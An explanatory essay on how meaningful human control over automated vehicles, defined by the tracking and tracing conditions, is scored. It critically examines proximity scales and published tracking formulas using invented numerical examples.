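# Measuring Tracking and Tracing: How Meaningful Human Control Is Scored in Working Human-Machine Systems

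## What tracking and tracing require, and what a degree of either would be

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of, and responsible for, what an automated system does, even when nobody is operating it directly. The phrase comes from arms control, where campaigners used it to object to weapons that pick their own targets. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology turned it into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Engineers and psychologists have since tried to score both, mostly in partly or fully self-driving cars. Whether such a score means anything depends on what the two conditions require and whether a system can meet them to different degrees.

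### From weapons to cars

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, collect the main objections to such weapons. Critics doubt that robots of the near future can draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as the one between a combatant and a civilian. Some hold that a machine should never decide about a human life, however good the machine is. And after a wrongful killing, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. The campaign group Article 36 responded to these worries with the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Scholars and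 policy-makers largely agreed with the principle but lacked a detailed account of what it meant, so nobody could derive rules or design guidelines from it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control. Someone can press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, without the information or options to do anything else. Someone can also make a real causal difference to the outcome but lack meaningful control because she cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not know what the machine can do. Declaring such a person responsible does not help much. Criminal law typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so the declaration would be unfair to her and hard to enforce in court. Operating the machine directly is not always necessary for control either, since a commander who is far from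 an attack in space and time may still control it.

That last point made the theory attractive for cars. Engineers commonly classify driving automation by the levels set by the standards body SAE International. At Levels 0 to 2 the human is driving and must supervise constantly, even if the car steers and controls its own speed, as it does at Level 2 (partial automation). At Level 3 the car does the whole driving task within the conditions it was designed for, but the human must take over when prompted. At Levels 4 and 5 the human no longer has that duty, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. The levels describe who does what, not how much meaningful human control there is, and a higher level need not mean less of it. For example, a slow Level 4 shuttle on a fenced lane may be under better control than a Level 2 car whose driver believes it can detect everything. Cavalcante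 Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, even object to measuring autonomy itself on a single ordered scale, because such a scale ignores context and differences of function.

### Reasons-responsiveness

Both conditions adapt a theory of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action, which Fischer and Ravizza (1998) develop in detail. They are compatibilists, or close to it, and think people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have a complete causal explanation. On their view, responsibility requires "guidance control". The process that actually led to the action, which they call the mechanism, must respond to reasons in the right way, and it must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and the like.

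Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises and so to act differently when they differ. An agoraphobic who sees from his window that someone in the street needs help may have intact receptivity but poor reactivity, because he recognises that he ought to go down but is unable to.

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three forms of reasons-responsiveness, which differ in how reliably a person must recognise reasons and act on them to be responsible. In the strong form, on the usual reading, if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it and do otherwise. They think this is too strict, since anyone who knowingly does wrong out of weakness would fail the test and would not count as responsible. The weak form requires only some possible scenario in which the person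 recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. They think this is too lenient. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) retells their example of Eric, who regards a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but would see no such reason in a price of $1,001 or $2,000. Eric recognises a reason at one price but plainly does not understand it.

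Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on a moderate form that requires more of receptivity than of reactivity. Receptivity must be regular, meaning that the person recognises reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an outsider who knows her values could understand. Reactivity can be weak, so it is enough that she acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one scenario. Critics have objected that this requirement is too weak. Alfred Mele found it inadequate in a review of the book, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) starts from his objection. Michael McKenna suggested requiring more than one scenario. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility takes a much stronger kind of responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza demand. The critics' worry seems hard to dismiss for machines. Nobody would want to call it control if a car stopped for a brick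 wall but ignored every cyclist, yet that car would react to a sufficient reason in at least one scenario.

Testing whether a mechanism responds to reasons requires holding it fixed while the reasons change, because the theory concerns what the actual mechanism would do under other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Frank Zappa playing the banjo while a demon stands by, ready to force him to play if he wavers. Zappa cannot do otherwise, but the demon never acts, and the deliberation that led him to play would have led him to do something else if Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked for the guitar. In a car, holding the mechanism fixed would mean keeping the same software, driver and operating rules in every variation of the test, since an update between runs changes the mechanism being tested.

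### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. The first half of guidance control then becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the effects.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if her belief follows the truth across possible situations, so that she believes it when it is true and would not have believed it had it been false. A system under meaningful human control has to follow both the morally relevant facts, such as whether there are children near the target, and what the relevant people would have reason to do in light of those facts. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking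 to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. The wolves in the training photographs mostly stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. On the available photographs it did as well as a classifier that recognised the animals themselves, and only a changed photograph could have revealed the difference. Similarly, a car's record of never hitting anyone on a sunny motorway doesn't show how it would behave in other conditions.

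The tracking condition deliberately leaves open whose reasons count. They may be the driver's, but also those of designers, legislators or the public, so a car that refuses to speed for an impatient driver can still be tracking somebody's relevant reasons. Tracking also does not make a system good. If a commander uses a weapon because she knows it cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks her bad reasons, and she is fully culpable. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, and this will make any attempt at scoring difficult, because two competent people can agree on every fact about a car's behaviour and still disagree on whether it tracks.

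Tracing adapts the second half of guidance control, which requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. In the standard example, a drunk driver may be in no state to be responsible for anything when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person at two times to many people and a machine. They require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does.

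The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Between them, the two groups have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but nobody has both, so the condition isn't met. Surveying each group separately and adding up the results would not reveal this gap.

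The wording is also ambiguous. Being "in a position to understand" seems to mean having access to information, such as a manual in the glove compartment. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a weapon may fall outside meaningful human control when commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs, however strict their legal duty, which seems to make tracing depend on people's actual state of mind. Anyone who wants to measure tracing must choose between these readings, because the first requires an audit of training and documents and the second requires testing the people.

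### What could vary by degree

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) presented tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, which suggests that a system either meets each one or doesn't. Even then, they allowed that someone may in practice have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) explicitly says that control is not binary, and gives a system a higher tracking value the better it responds to its controllers' reasons. One could measure this by counting how many of the relevant reasons the system responds to at all, or by counting the altered situations in which its behaviour changes as the reasons do. For tracing, the natural candidate for a measure is the knowledge and moral awareness of the best-placed person.

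These are different quantities, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten kinds of reason matter on a certain stretch of road, such as a cyclist needing room, an ambulance wanting to pass, or children leaving a school. For each kind, testers stage twenty situations in which the reason is present and the car should do something it otherwise wouldn't. Car A responds to nine of the ten kinds, but in only 12 of the 20 situations for each. Car B responds to six kinds, in 19 of the 20 situations for each. Car A's driver has taken a proper course, knows how often the car misses things, and knows that she is responsible for it. Car B's engineers know its blind spots and consider the driver responsible. The driver accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the blind spots.

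| | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of reason it responds to | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Altered situations in which it responds | 108 of 200 (54%) | 114 of 200 (57%) |
| Knowledge and moral awareness in one person | yes | no |

Car A is ahead on the first count and on tracing, while Car B is ahead on the second count. The second count also depends on the route, even when the cars stay the same. Suppose that Car A's nine kinds include all of Car B's six. On a road where only those six come up, Car B scores 95% and Car A 60%. On a road where only the other four come up, Car B scores zero and Car A 45%. All of this treats the ten kinds as equally important, but a parent outside the school would consider some more important than others.

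Philosophers have proposed their own measures of degree, which match neither count exactly. Coates and Swenson give the example of two friends who fail to pick you up from the airport. Marcia is depressed and could not get off the couch, while Thomas was watching a film he liked. Both meet the threshold for responsibility, since either would have left the house for a million dollars or a fire. But Thomas seems more to blame, and Coates and Swenson explain this by how much the situation would have to change before each friend acted on a sufficient reason. Thomas would have gone if the film had been slightly duller, whereas Marcia would have needed something like the fire. The degree of reactivity is therefore how close the actual situation is to the nearest possible one in which the mechanism reacts.

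For a car, the threshold would be whether it gives way when the cyclist glances over her shoulder or only once she has swerved into its path. That is a distance, whereas the share of altered situations is a proportion. A car could react to the faintest sign from a cyclist and to nothing else, and so do very well on the distance and badly on the proportion. The distance is also hard to put a number on. Coates and Swenson say that one has to judge the similarity of two situations as a whole, rather than by counting the facts they share. One more blade of grass on a lawn is normally a trivial difference, but what counts as trivial depends on the context.

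Coates and Swenson treat receptivity differently. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a shop. Both would have walked away if they had noticed the security cameras, so they are about equally reactive, yet Alexandra seems less to blame. Coates and Swenson attribute this to receptivity, which can vary in degree in two ways. A mechanism can be sensitive to a wider or narrower range of reasons, which is close to counting the kinds in the table. It can also recognise reasons in a more or less intelligible pattern, which has no counterpart in the table. Imagine a car that brakes for pedestrians at 30 or 50 kilometres an hour, but not at 40. It might respond in two thirds of the test runs, the same as a car that brakes at 30 and 40 but not at 50. A driver can learn the second car's limit, but the first car's responses, like Eric's to the ticket prices, follow a less intelligible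 pattern.

Philosophers have not settled any of this. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, takes as a starting point that an action is free to the extent that the agent, in acting, was sensitive to reasons for or against it, so the freedom of the act itself comes in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza, as Coates and Swenson report, regard responsibility as a threshold and hold that only blameworthiness comes in degrees. If they are right, a finely graded score of control matters for responsibility mainly near the threshold. Even blame may depend on more than difficulty, since one of two people who find it equally hard to do the right thing may act for much worse reasons.

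Applying the idea to machines instead of persons also needs care. For Coates and Swenson, less responsiveness generally means less responsibility. Applied naively, this would mean that a manufacturer that sold a thoroughly unresponsive car bears less responsibility for the harm the car did. Their treatment of a hard case suggests a solution. A racist whose years of hateful thoughts have dulled his sense of other people's claims keeps most of his responsibility, because he chose those thoughts while he could still see what was wrong with them. Similarly, the manufacturer's responsibility would trace back to its decision to sell the car. A low tracking score therefore shows that something is wrong with control, but tracing is needed to find out who, if anyone, has to answer for it.

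The Delft theorists Santoni de Sio and colleagues say their theory does not settle which degree of control makes someone a suitable bearer of responsibility, or how much responsibility that person then bears. They say the answers depend on further philosophical, cultural and social matters. Several people may meet the tracking and tracing conditions to different extents at once, and the person who satisfies tracing need not be the one whose reasons the system tracks. The theorists also grant that notions such as reasons-responsiveness are "not meant to be quantified" and will keep a qualitative element, although the same paper presents an ordering of agents by their closeness to the vehicle's behaviour and a six-point score for tracing. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the framework that must be resolved before designers can take it much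 further. A score for control therefore does not include a threshold for responsibility, and setting one requires a moral judgement in addition to the measurement.

### What a measure has to live up to

Psychologists have long measured things that nobody can see, such as intelligence and anxiety, and their standards apply here with little change. The first is construct validity, the extent to which an indicator (an observable sign of a concept) measures the concept it is said to measure. The wolf classifier failed this standard because its answers, though always definite, depended on snow rather than wolves. Similarly, a camera that records how long a driver looks at the road may provide some evidence of whether she could step in, but it doesn't measure whether she knows what the car cannot do, still less whether she knows that she will answer for it. Construct validity is unusually hard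 to check for tracking and tracing, because there is no independent measure of meaningful human control to compare the indicator with. Researchers can only check whether the indicator changes when, and only when, the theory implies that it should. The case in which knowledge was divided between the programmers and the commanders is a useful test, because a high tracing score there would mean that the indicator was measuring something else.

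Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has stayed the same. When people do the scoring, the central question is inter-rater agreement, which is whether independent raters give the same case the same score. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as with bathroom scales that always show three kilos too many. But a score that depends mostly on who did the rating cannot be a good measure of the car. Raters of tracking can disagree about what the car did or about which reasons it should have followed. Better data would resolve only the first kind of disagreement.

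Ratings from 1 to 6 appear to be ordinal, meaning that they only put things in order. Nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, just as the gap between first and second place in a race may be a second or an hour. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps, so differences and averages are meaningful. Saying that one car is under twice as much control as another would also require a true zero.

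If a scale records only order, comparing systems by their average ratings can give a result that depends on how the categories are numbered. Suppose that one system gets a 2 and a 5 from its two raters, and another gets two 3s. The first system has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. Renumbering the six categories 1, 2, 5, 5.5, 6 and 7 preserves their order, so the new numbers are as valid as the old. The first system now has a 2 and a 6, which average 4, and the second has two 5s, which average 5, so the second ranks higher. Comparing the lowest ratings favours the second system under either numbering, because a minimum depends only on order.

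Percentages are safer as counts of situations, but equal steps in situations need not be equal steps in control. Going from 108 situations to 114 adds as many as going from 114 to 120. If only the second six involve children, though, they matter more than the first six.

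## The proximity scale of reasons and agents

Anyone scoring tracking first needs to know which reasons the system is supposed to follow. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) proposes a proximity scale for dual-mode vehicles, which a person can either drive or hand over to automation. The scale orders people's reasons by how closely they bear on a given behaviour of the system. A society's values and norms are at the distal end, plans such as getting home are in the middle, and momentary intentions such as steering right are at the proximal end.

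### Where the scale comes from

The traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels in 1985. A driver plans the trip at the strategic level, carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers and brakes at the operational level. Each level constrains the ones below it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio borrow this layering but think its standard for control is too weak. Software can have operational control of a car in Michon's sense, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. A person could also count as in control merely because the car is going roughly where she planned, even if she doesn't understand how it gets there. Michon's model also describes only one driver's tasks, so it leaves out legislators.

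Philosophers had already described reasons that are further removed from action. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished intentions at different distances from action: opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight. She also thought that intentions matter because they make sense of what people do, rather than because they cause it. This suits the scale, since a legislator can help explain why a car gives way without ever operating it. Michael Bratman added that intentions for later usually belong to larger plans, which limit what a person can consistently intend in the meantime. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms give people reasons in much the same way. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combine these ideas and apply them to a whole system of people, vehicles and roads.

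A reason's position on the scale depends on time and complexity. Only relative time matters. If someone on Earth steers a rover on Mars away from a crater, the rover responds about 14 minutes later, but her intention to steer is still more proximal than her plan for the day's route. Distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect behaviour through simpler ones. A driver's plan to get home, for instance, breaks down into intentions to turn, brake and change lanes. A train passenger can also plan to get home, but without any of these smaller intentions.

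### A lane change, step by step

Several reasons can explain the same movement. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day.

The analyst first chooses a specific behaviour, such as a car in automated mode moving into the left lane of a motorway to overtake a lorry while another car approaches from behind in that lane. The analyst then lists the people and institutions with reasons bearing on this movement and orders their reasons from distal to proximal.

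| Position | Whose reason | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (most distal) | Legislator | Anyone changing lanes should give way to traffic already in the lane |
| 2 | Manufacturer | The car should move only into a large gap, so that customers trust it |
| 3 | Driver | She wants to be home by six |
| 4 | Neighbouring driver | He wants to keep his speed until he has passed the lorry |
| 5 (most proximal) | Driver | She wants to move left now |

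The driver appears twice because the scale orders reasons, and orders people only by the reasons they typically have. The neighbouring driver is harder to place. His intention is simple and immediate, which puts it near the proximal end. But he has no controls in this car, and his intention affects its behaviour only if the sensors detect him and the software leaves him room, perhaps because of the legislator's rule. This makes his influence rather remote. As Veluwenkamp notes, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly, so two careful people could place the neighbour differently.

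### An order without weights

The result is a ranked list. It would be the same whether a car waits for the neighbour to pass or cuts in front of him, so it cannot show how well the car tracks anyone's reasons. Numerical tracking scores are meant to measure this.

The list can still help locate a failure of control. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car was responsive to his proximal reasons, since it would have braked if he had. But it failed to respond to his more distal intention to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and stop when he did not respond to its earlier warnings. They conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes the system respond better to the relevant reasons.

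The order also doesn't show which reason should take priority. Suppose an engineer uses the positions in the table as weights, so that closer reasons count for more. The driver's two reasons favour moving now and add up to 8, while the other three favour waiting and add up to 7, so the car moves. But the numbering could just as well run from 3 to 7. Under the same road conditions, the car would then wait, because the reasons for moving would add up to 12 and the reasons for waiting to 13.

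Adding up positions also counts some reasons twice. The driver's intention to move left is part of her plan to be home by six, so it isn't a separate reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the scale as continuous and let people divide it into as many classes as the context requires. Splitting her plan into "pass the lorry" and "reach the exit by half past five" would therefore increase the total in favour of moving left without adding a reason.

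Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale's order to settle conflicts between reasons in one illustration. Their imaginary car responds to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal reason that passes this test. Lucy, driving manually in fog, would have gone straight into a wrecked car, but her vehicle steers around it because she also plans to get home safely. John sees the wreck and wants to drive on. His vehicle pulls over and a voice tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stress that this is only one possible policy, which favours safety and social rules over the user's freedom. The scale alone doesn't set this priority and is equally compatible with letting John drive on.

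Always putting distal reasons first can also go wrong. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for industry and regulators by Calvert, Johnsen and George, describes a car stuck behind double-parked vehicles because it will not cross a solid line. A traffic management centre could give it permission to cross in that one situation. Under the policy in John's car, the vehicle would apparently have to stay where it was until someone wrote an exception into the general rule, because that rule is more distal than the instruction for this street.

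Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a deeper problem with reading proximity as a numerical value, which is that reasons may not share a common unit. In Raz's example, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value. Kozlovski also imagines a computer that weights the facts of a mutiny and calculates the best response, even though several might be reasonable.

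This objection to using positions as weights seems right, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is not meant to be an absolute value. The objection still has some force against the policy in John's car, which settles every conflict between a distal and a proximal reason, even when the reasons themselves don't determine the choice.

### Adding the vehicle and the road

The original scale covers only human reasons and the people who have them. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, add a row for the vehicle and another for the infrastructure, each running from distal to proximal. They also explicitly place designers and policymakers in the human row, between society and the people in the car.

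The new rows show where human reasons can be built in. If a car's sensors work badly in low light, the manufacturer can restrict automated driving to daylight, which serves the human reason not to hurt anyone. Such a restriction is part of the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its automation is meant to work. Calvert and colleagues place it towards the distal end of the vehicle row. How the control software optimises and limits its own functions is more proximal. In the infrastructure row, road design and traffic management centres are distal, while signals and road markings are proximal.

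In the lane-change example, the manufacturer's preference for a large gap therefore has two positions. The people who chose it are towards the distal end of the human row, but the resulting limit in the software is near the proximal end of the vehicle row. Calvert and colleagues admit that some placements are debatable, but say the exact location is not critical because the positions only help to organise the framework. That is reasonable for a checklist, but it is another reason not to calculate with the positions. The same caution applies to their formula for the designer's aim, in which the vehicle's reasons approximate human reasons plus a buffer, *b*. The buffer may be extra time for a handover or a request for the driver's confirmation, so the plus sign cannot mean ordinary addition.

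Calvert and colleagues draw both conditions on this diagram. For tracking, lines connect the parts of the vehicle and road to the human reasons they should follow. For tracing, lines connect the human agents to the parts of the system they can control. They illustrate this control with a change to Tesla's software. In late 2021, the American road safety regulator began investigating Teslas that allowed people to play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing. Within a week of the investigation's start, Tesla locked the games in moving cars. The regulator and the designers changed what every driver could do, even though they were far removed from the driving itself.

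Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, likewise says that the extended scale can include aspects of tracing. But a line from the manufacturer to the car shows only that the manufacturer can influence the car, which is not enough for tracing. In the earlier example of a weapon whose programmers and commanders each met only half of the condition, the diagram would have a line from each group but would not show that neither met the full condition. Calvert considers the original scale abstract, and says this led him and his colleagues to develop the evaluation cascade, which scores tracing numerically.

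### Whose reasons count

The method does not determine who belongs on the list. The table above includes the neighbouring driver, but someone else could have left him out, or added the lorry driver and the people who live beside the motorway. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this, calling the choice of reasons a normative question on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree. They do not claim that cars ought to treat John as his car did.

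Veluwenkamp objected in 2022 that the proximity scale does not distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, which he treats as a mental state, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of acting. The two can differ at any point on the scale. If the driver in the lane-change example believes that the left lane is clear, she has a motivating reason to move left, but the approaching car gives her a normative reason to wait. Both reasons are proximal, so they fall at the same end of the scale.

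Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind it do. An addict with an irresistible craving acts on her motivating reasons all the time, but she can't act on her good reasons to stop, so she isn't in control.

If he is right, it is harder to say whose reasons count. Some moral theories hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, that is, reasons for everyone. The standard example is classical utilitarianism, on which people should do whatever produces the most happiness. On such a theory, if the driver has a reason to prevent a collision, the manufacturer and the legislator have that reason equally, and no reasons belong to her alone. The proximity scale could still order the reasons, but knowing which ones the car tracks would not show who controls it or who is responsible.

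Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to rejecting many versions of consequentialism. They could track motivating reasons instead, but would lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. He prefers the third response, in which only tracing deals with responsibility and tracking concerns the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them.

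Kozlovski doubts that normative reasons are always the right target. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. Whether the addict's wish counts depends on how much authority people should have over their own cars, which is a moral and political question.

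In their white paper, Calvert and colleagues want society to decide which human reasons matter most, with governments and regulators taking the lead and consulting carmakers, drivers' organisations and other groups. These parties would also check whether laws and policies already express those reasons, and look for reasons not yet reflected in the vehicle or the road. This is sensible, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much a neighbouring driver's convenience matters. But it means that any tracking score depends on which reasons are listed. If the list for the lane change contains only the driver's reasons, a car that forces the neighbour to brake hard may get a perfect tracking score.

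## Scoring how well a vehicle's behaviour follows human reasons

Once someone has listed the relevant reasons, a score can measure either whether the vehicle does what those reasons favour (a match) or whether its behaviour changes when the reasons change (a response). Tracking requires a response, but a match is much easier to measure.

A car can score well without responding to human reasons, as an invented example shows. A car comes up behind a slow cyclist 20 times. In 16 cases there is oncoming traffic and the car should wait. In the other four the road is empty and it should overtake. A car that always waits is right in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. Another car takes account of oncoming traffic but misjudges five cases, so it is right in 75%. The car that always waits scores higher, although it would stay behind the cyclist even on an empty road. To detect this, testers would need a second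 measurement that repeats each scene with one reason changed, for example by adding an oncoming car to the empty road. Three published methods score tracking in a vehicle that has to decide whether to pass a cyclist, and only the latest, CARE-Drive, includes such a measurement.

### A car that learns to overtake

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, turned parts of the theory into equations and tried them out on a simulated Level 4 car in a city street. They define meaningful human control as the sum of a tracking score and a tracing score. The tracking score is itself a sum:

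tracking = safety + duration

Safety represents a general human intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe, and duration represents the driver's intention to finish the trip quickly. The safety value depends on the logarithms of two gaps, one between the car and the cyclist and one between the car and the centre line, each divided by the car's speed. Because of the logarithm, the value drops steeply when the car gets very close to the cyclist or the centre line but changes little when the gaps are large. Calvert and Mecacci limit the value to between 0 and 1. The duration value falls as the car takes longer to pass and as its speed differs more from the speed the driver wants, with weights of 0.8 for the time and 0.2 for the speed.

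The tracing score is the product of knowledge and capacity. Knowledge starts at a base level of 0.4 and rises towards 1 with every cyclist the car encounters, while capacity falls with the share of overtakes that went badly. The car pulls out as soon as

2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > duration

The 2 only balances the two sides. A long wait lowers the duration value, so it makes the car more willing to overtake.

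The simulated car met the cyclist 200 times and had up to 60 seconds to pass each time. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and swayed from side to side, partly at random, and the car's desired speed was 12 metres per second. Once the car started to overtake, it continued without checking again. If the cyclist swerved into its path, the model recorded a bad experience, which lowered the car's capacity and added a centimetre to the gap it aimed for. Over the encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner and its control score rose.

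The rising score is weak evidence that control improved. The car chose its gap and speed to maximise the tracking score, and Calvert and Mecacci judged it by that score. Measured knowledge rises with the number of encounters even if the car has learned nothing from them. This knowledge is also largely the vehicle's own experience, whereas tracing requires a person who understands the system. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers know their role.

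The safety formula as printed also conflicts with the simulation's results. The simulated lane leaves about 1.2 metres of free width, so both gaps in metres are far smaller numbers than the speed in metres per second. With the reported settings, this makes both logarithms negative, so the cut-off sets the safety value to zero and the car never overtakes. The simulated car did overtake, so the simulation must have differed from the printed version.

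Calvert and Mecacci excluded norms, values, moral standards and the law because of their "immense complexity", and they call many of their own choices arbitrary. They say there is no evidence for or against adding the parts with equal weights. They multiply knowledge by capacity because each is useless without the other, but one could argue similarly about safety. With an equally weighted sum, a car that scores 0 on safety and 1 on duration gets the same tracking score as a car that scores 0.5 on both.

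The simulated car reacts to some changes, since it waits for the cyclist to sway away and becomes more likely to overtake as time passes. But Calvert and Mecacci never varied the reasons themselves, for instance by running the same encounters with a driver who is in no hurry. The tracking score depends only on gaps, speed and time, so a car that keeps its distance because it has detected a cyclist gets the same score as one that always drives in that position.

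### Four ways of dealing with a cyclist

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, also add up reasons, but they distinguish between the people who have them and give each person a weight. They score a trajectory, which is a planned path with a position and speed for every moment. With three people who have one reason each, the formula is

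S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the trajectory satisfies one person's reason. The weights w add up to 1, and B is a balance factor that penalises unequal weights. In the general version, each person can have several reasons, each with its own weight.

Suryana and colleagues based their scenario on a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road where double solid lines prohibited overtaking. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit, 3.5-metre lanes and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough room and doesn't want a car close behind for long.

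The same formula turns each reason into a number. The value is 1 as long as the car stays within some limit, such as the time a driver will tolerate behind a cyclist. Beyond the limit it decays exponentially as e^(−0.2x), where x is the number of metres or seconds by which the car exceeds the limit. The cyclist's reason combines two such values, one for distance and one for following time, which are multiplied together. F is the average of a person's values over the whole trajectory.

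The simulated car first followed the cyclist until the car's score fell below 0.7, which triggered a search for alternatives. Suryana and colleagues then compared four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

The constants help to explain this result. A car one metre over the centre line gets 0.82 from the policymaker, and one that is a metre too close to the cyclist gets 0.82 from the cyclist for distance. But a car that has followed for ten seconds too long gets only 0.14 from both the driver and the cyclist for following time. The decay constant is always 0.2, sometimes per metre and sometimes per second. Under the formula, a metre over a double solid line therefore scores no worse than one second of excess waiting, and nothing in the paper justifies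 treating them as equivalent. Giving the reasons equal weights does not make them equally important if their scales are arbitrary. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer may consider legality all or nothing, in which case the policymaker's value would be 0 whenever the car is over the line.

Averaging over time also makes brief dangers look small. If a car is a metre too close to the cyclist for two seconds of a 20-second trajectory, its distance score averages 0.98 but falls to 0.82 at its lowest. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft, revises the framework and treats the average as only one of several ways to combine scores from different moments. It still uses the average, however, and reports the same ranking. The thesis also shows where the score would fit in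 a real vehicle. The planner would propose several trajectories, the scoring module would rate them, and the planner would pass the best one to the controller that steers and brakes.

The score tests only whether the vehicle's behaviour matches human reasons, not whether it responds to them. A car that always squeezes past cyclists would get the top score in this scene. None of the three people's functions includes oncoming traffic, so a lorry in the opposite lane would not lower the score of any trajectory. The planner would presumably reject a path that leads to a collision, but the score would not record that response. Suryana and colleagues could test for response by giving the same planner the scene with and without the lorry and checking whether the chosen trajectory changes. They would first need a function that values the lorry driver's safety.

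### Where the weights come from

Suryana and colleagues start from equal weights as a simplification, then vary them. Putting most of the weight on the driver favours the small gap, putting it on the cyclist favours the large gap, and putting it on the policymaker favours staying behind. Small changes in the weights can change which option scores highest.

Invented values for two trajectories show how abrupt this is. The last three columns give the weighted sum before the balance factor is applied, first with equal weights, then with a policymaker weight of 0.55, and then with 0.56. In the last two cases, the remaining weight is split evenly among the others.

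| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Policymaker 0.55 | Policymaker 0.56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.798 | 0.802 |
| Overtake | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A change of 0.01 in one weight reverses the decision, and nobody could justify choosing 0.56 over 0.55. The change barely affects the sums, so reporting that the two options are nearly tied would be more informative than reporting a winner.

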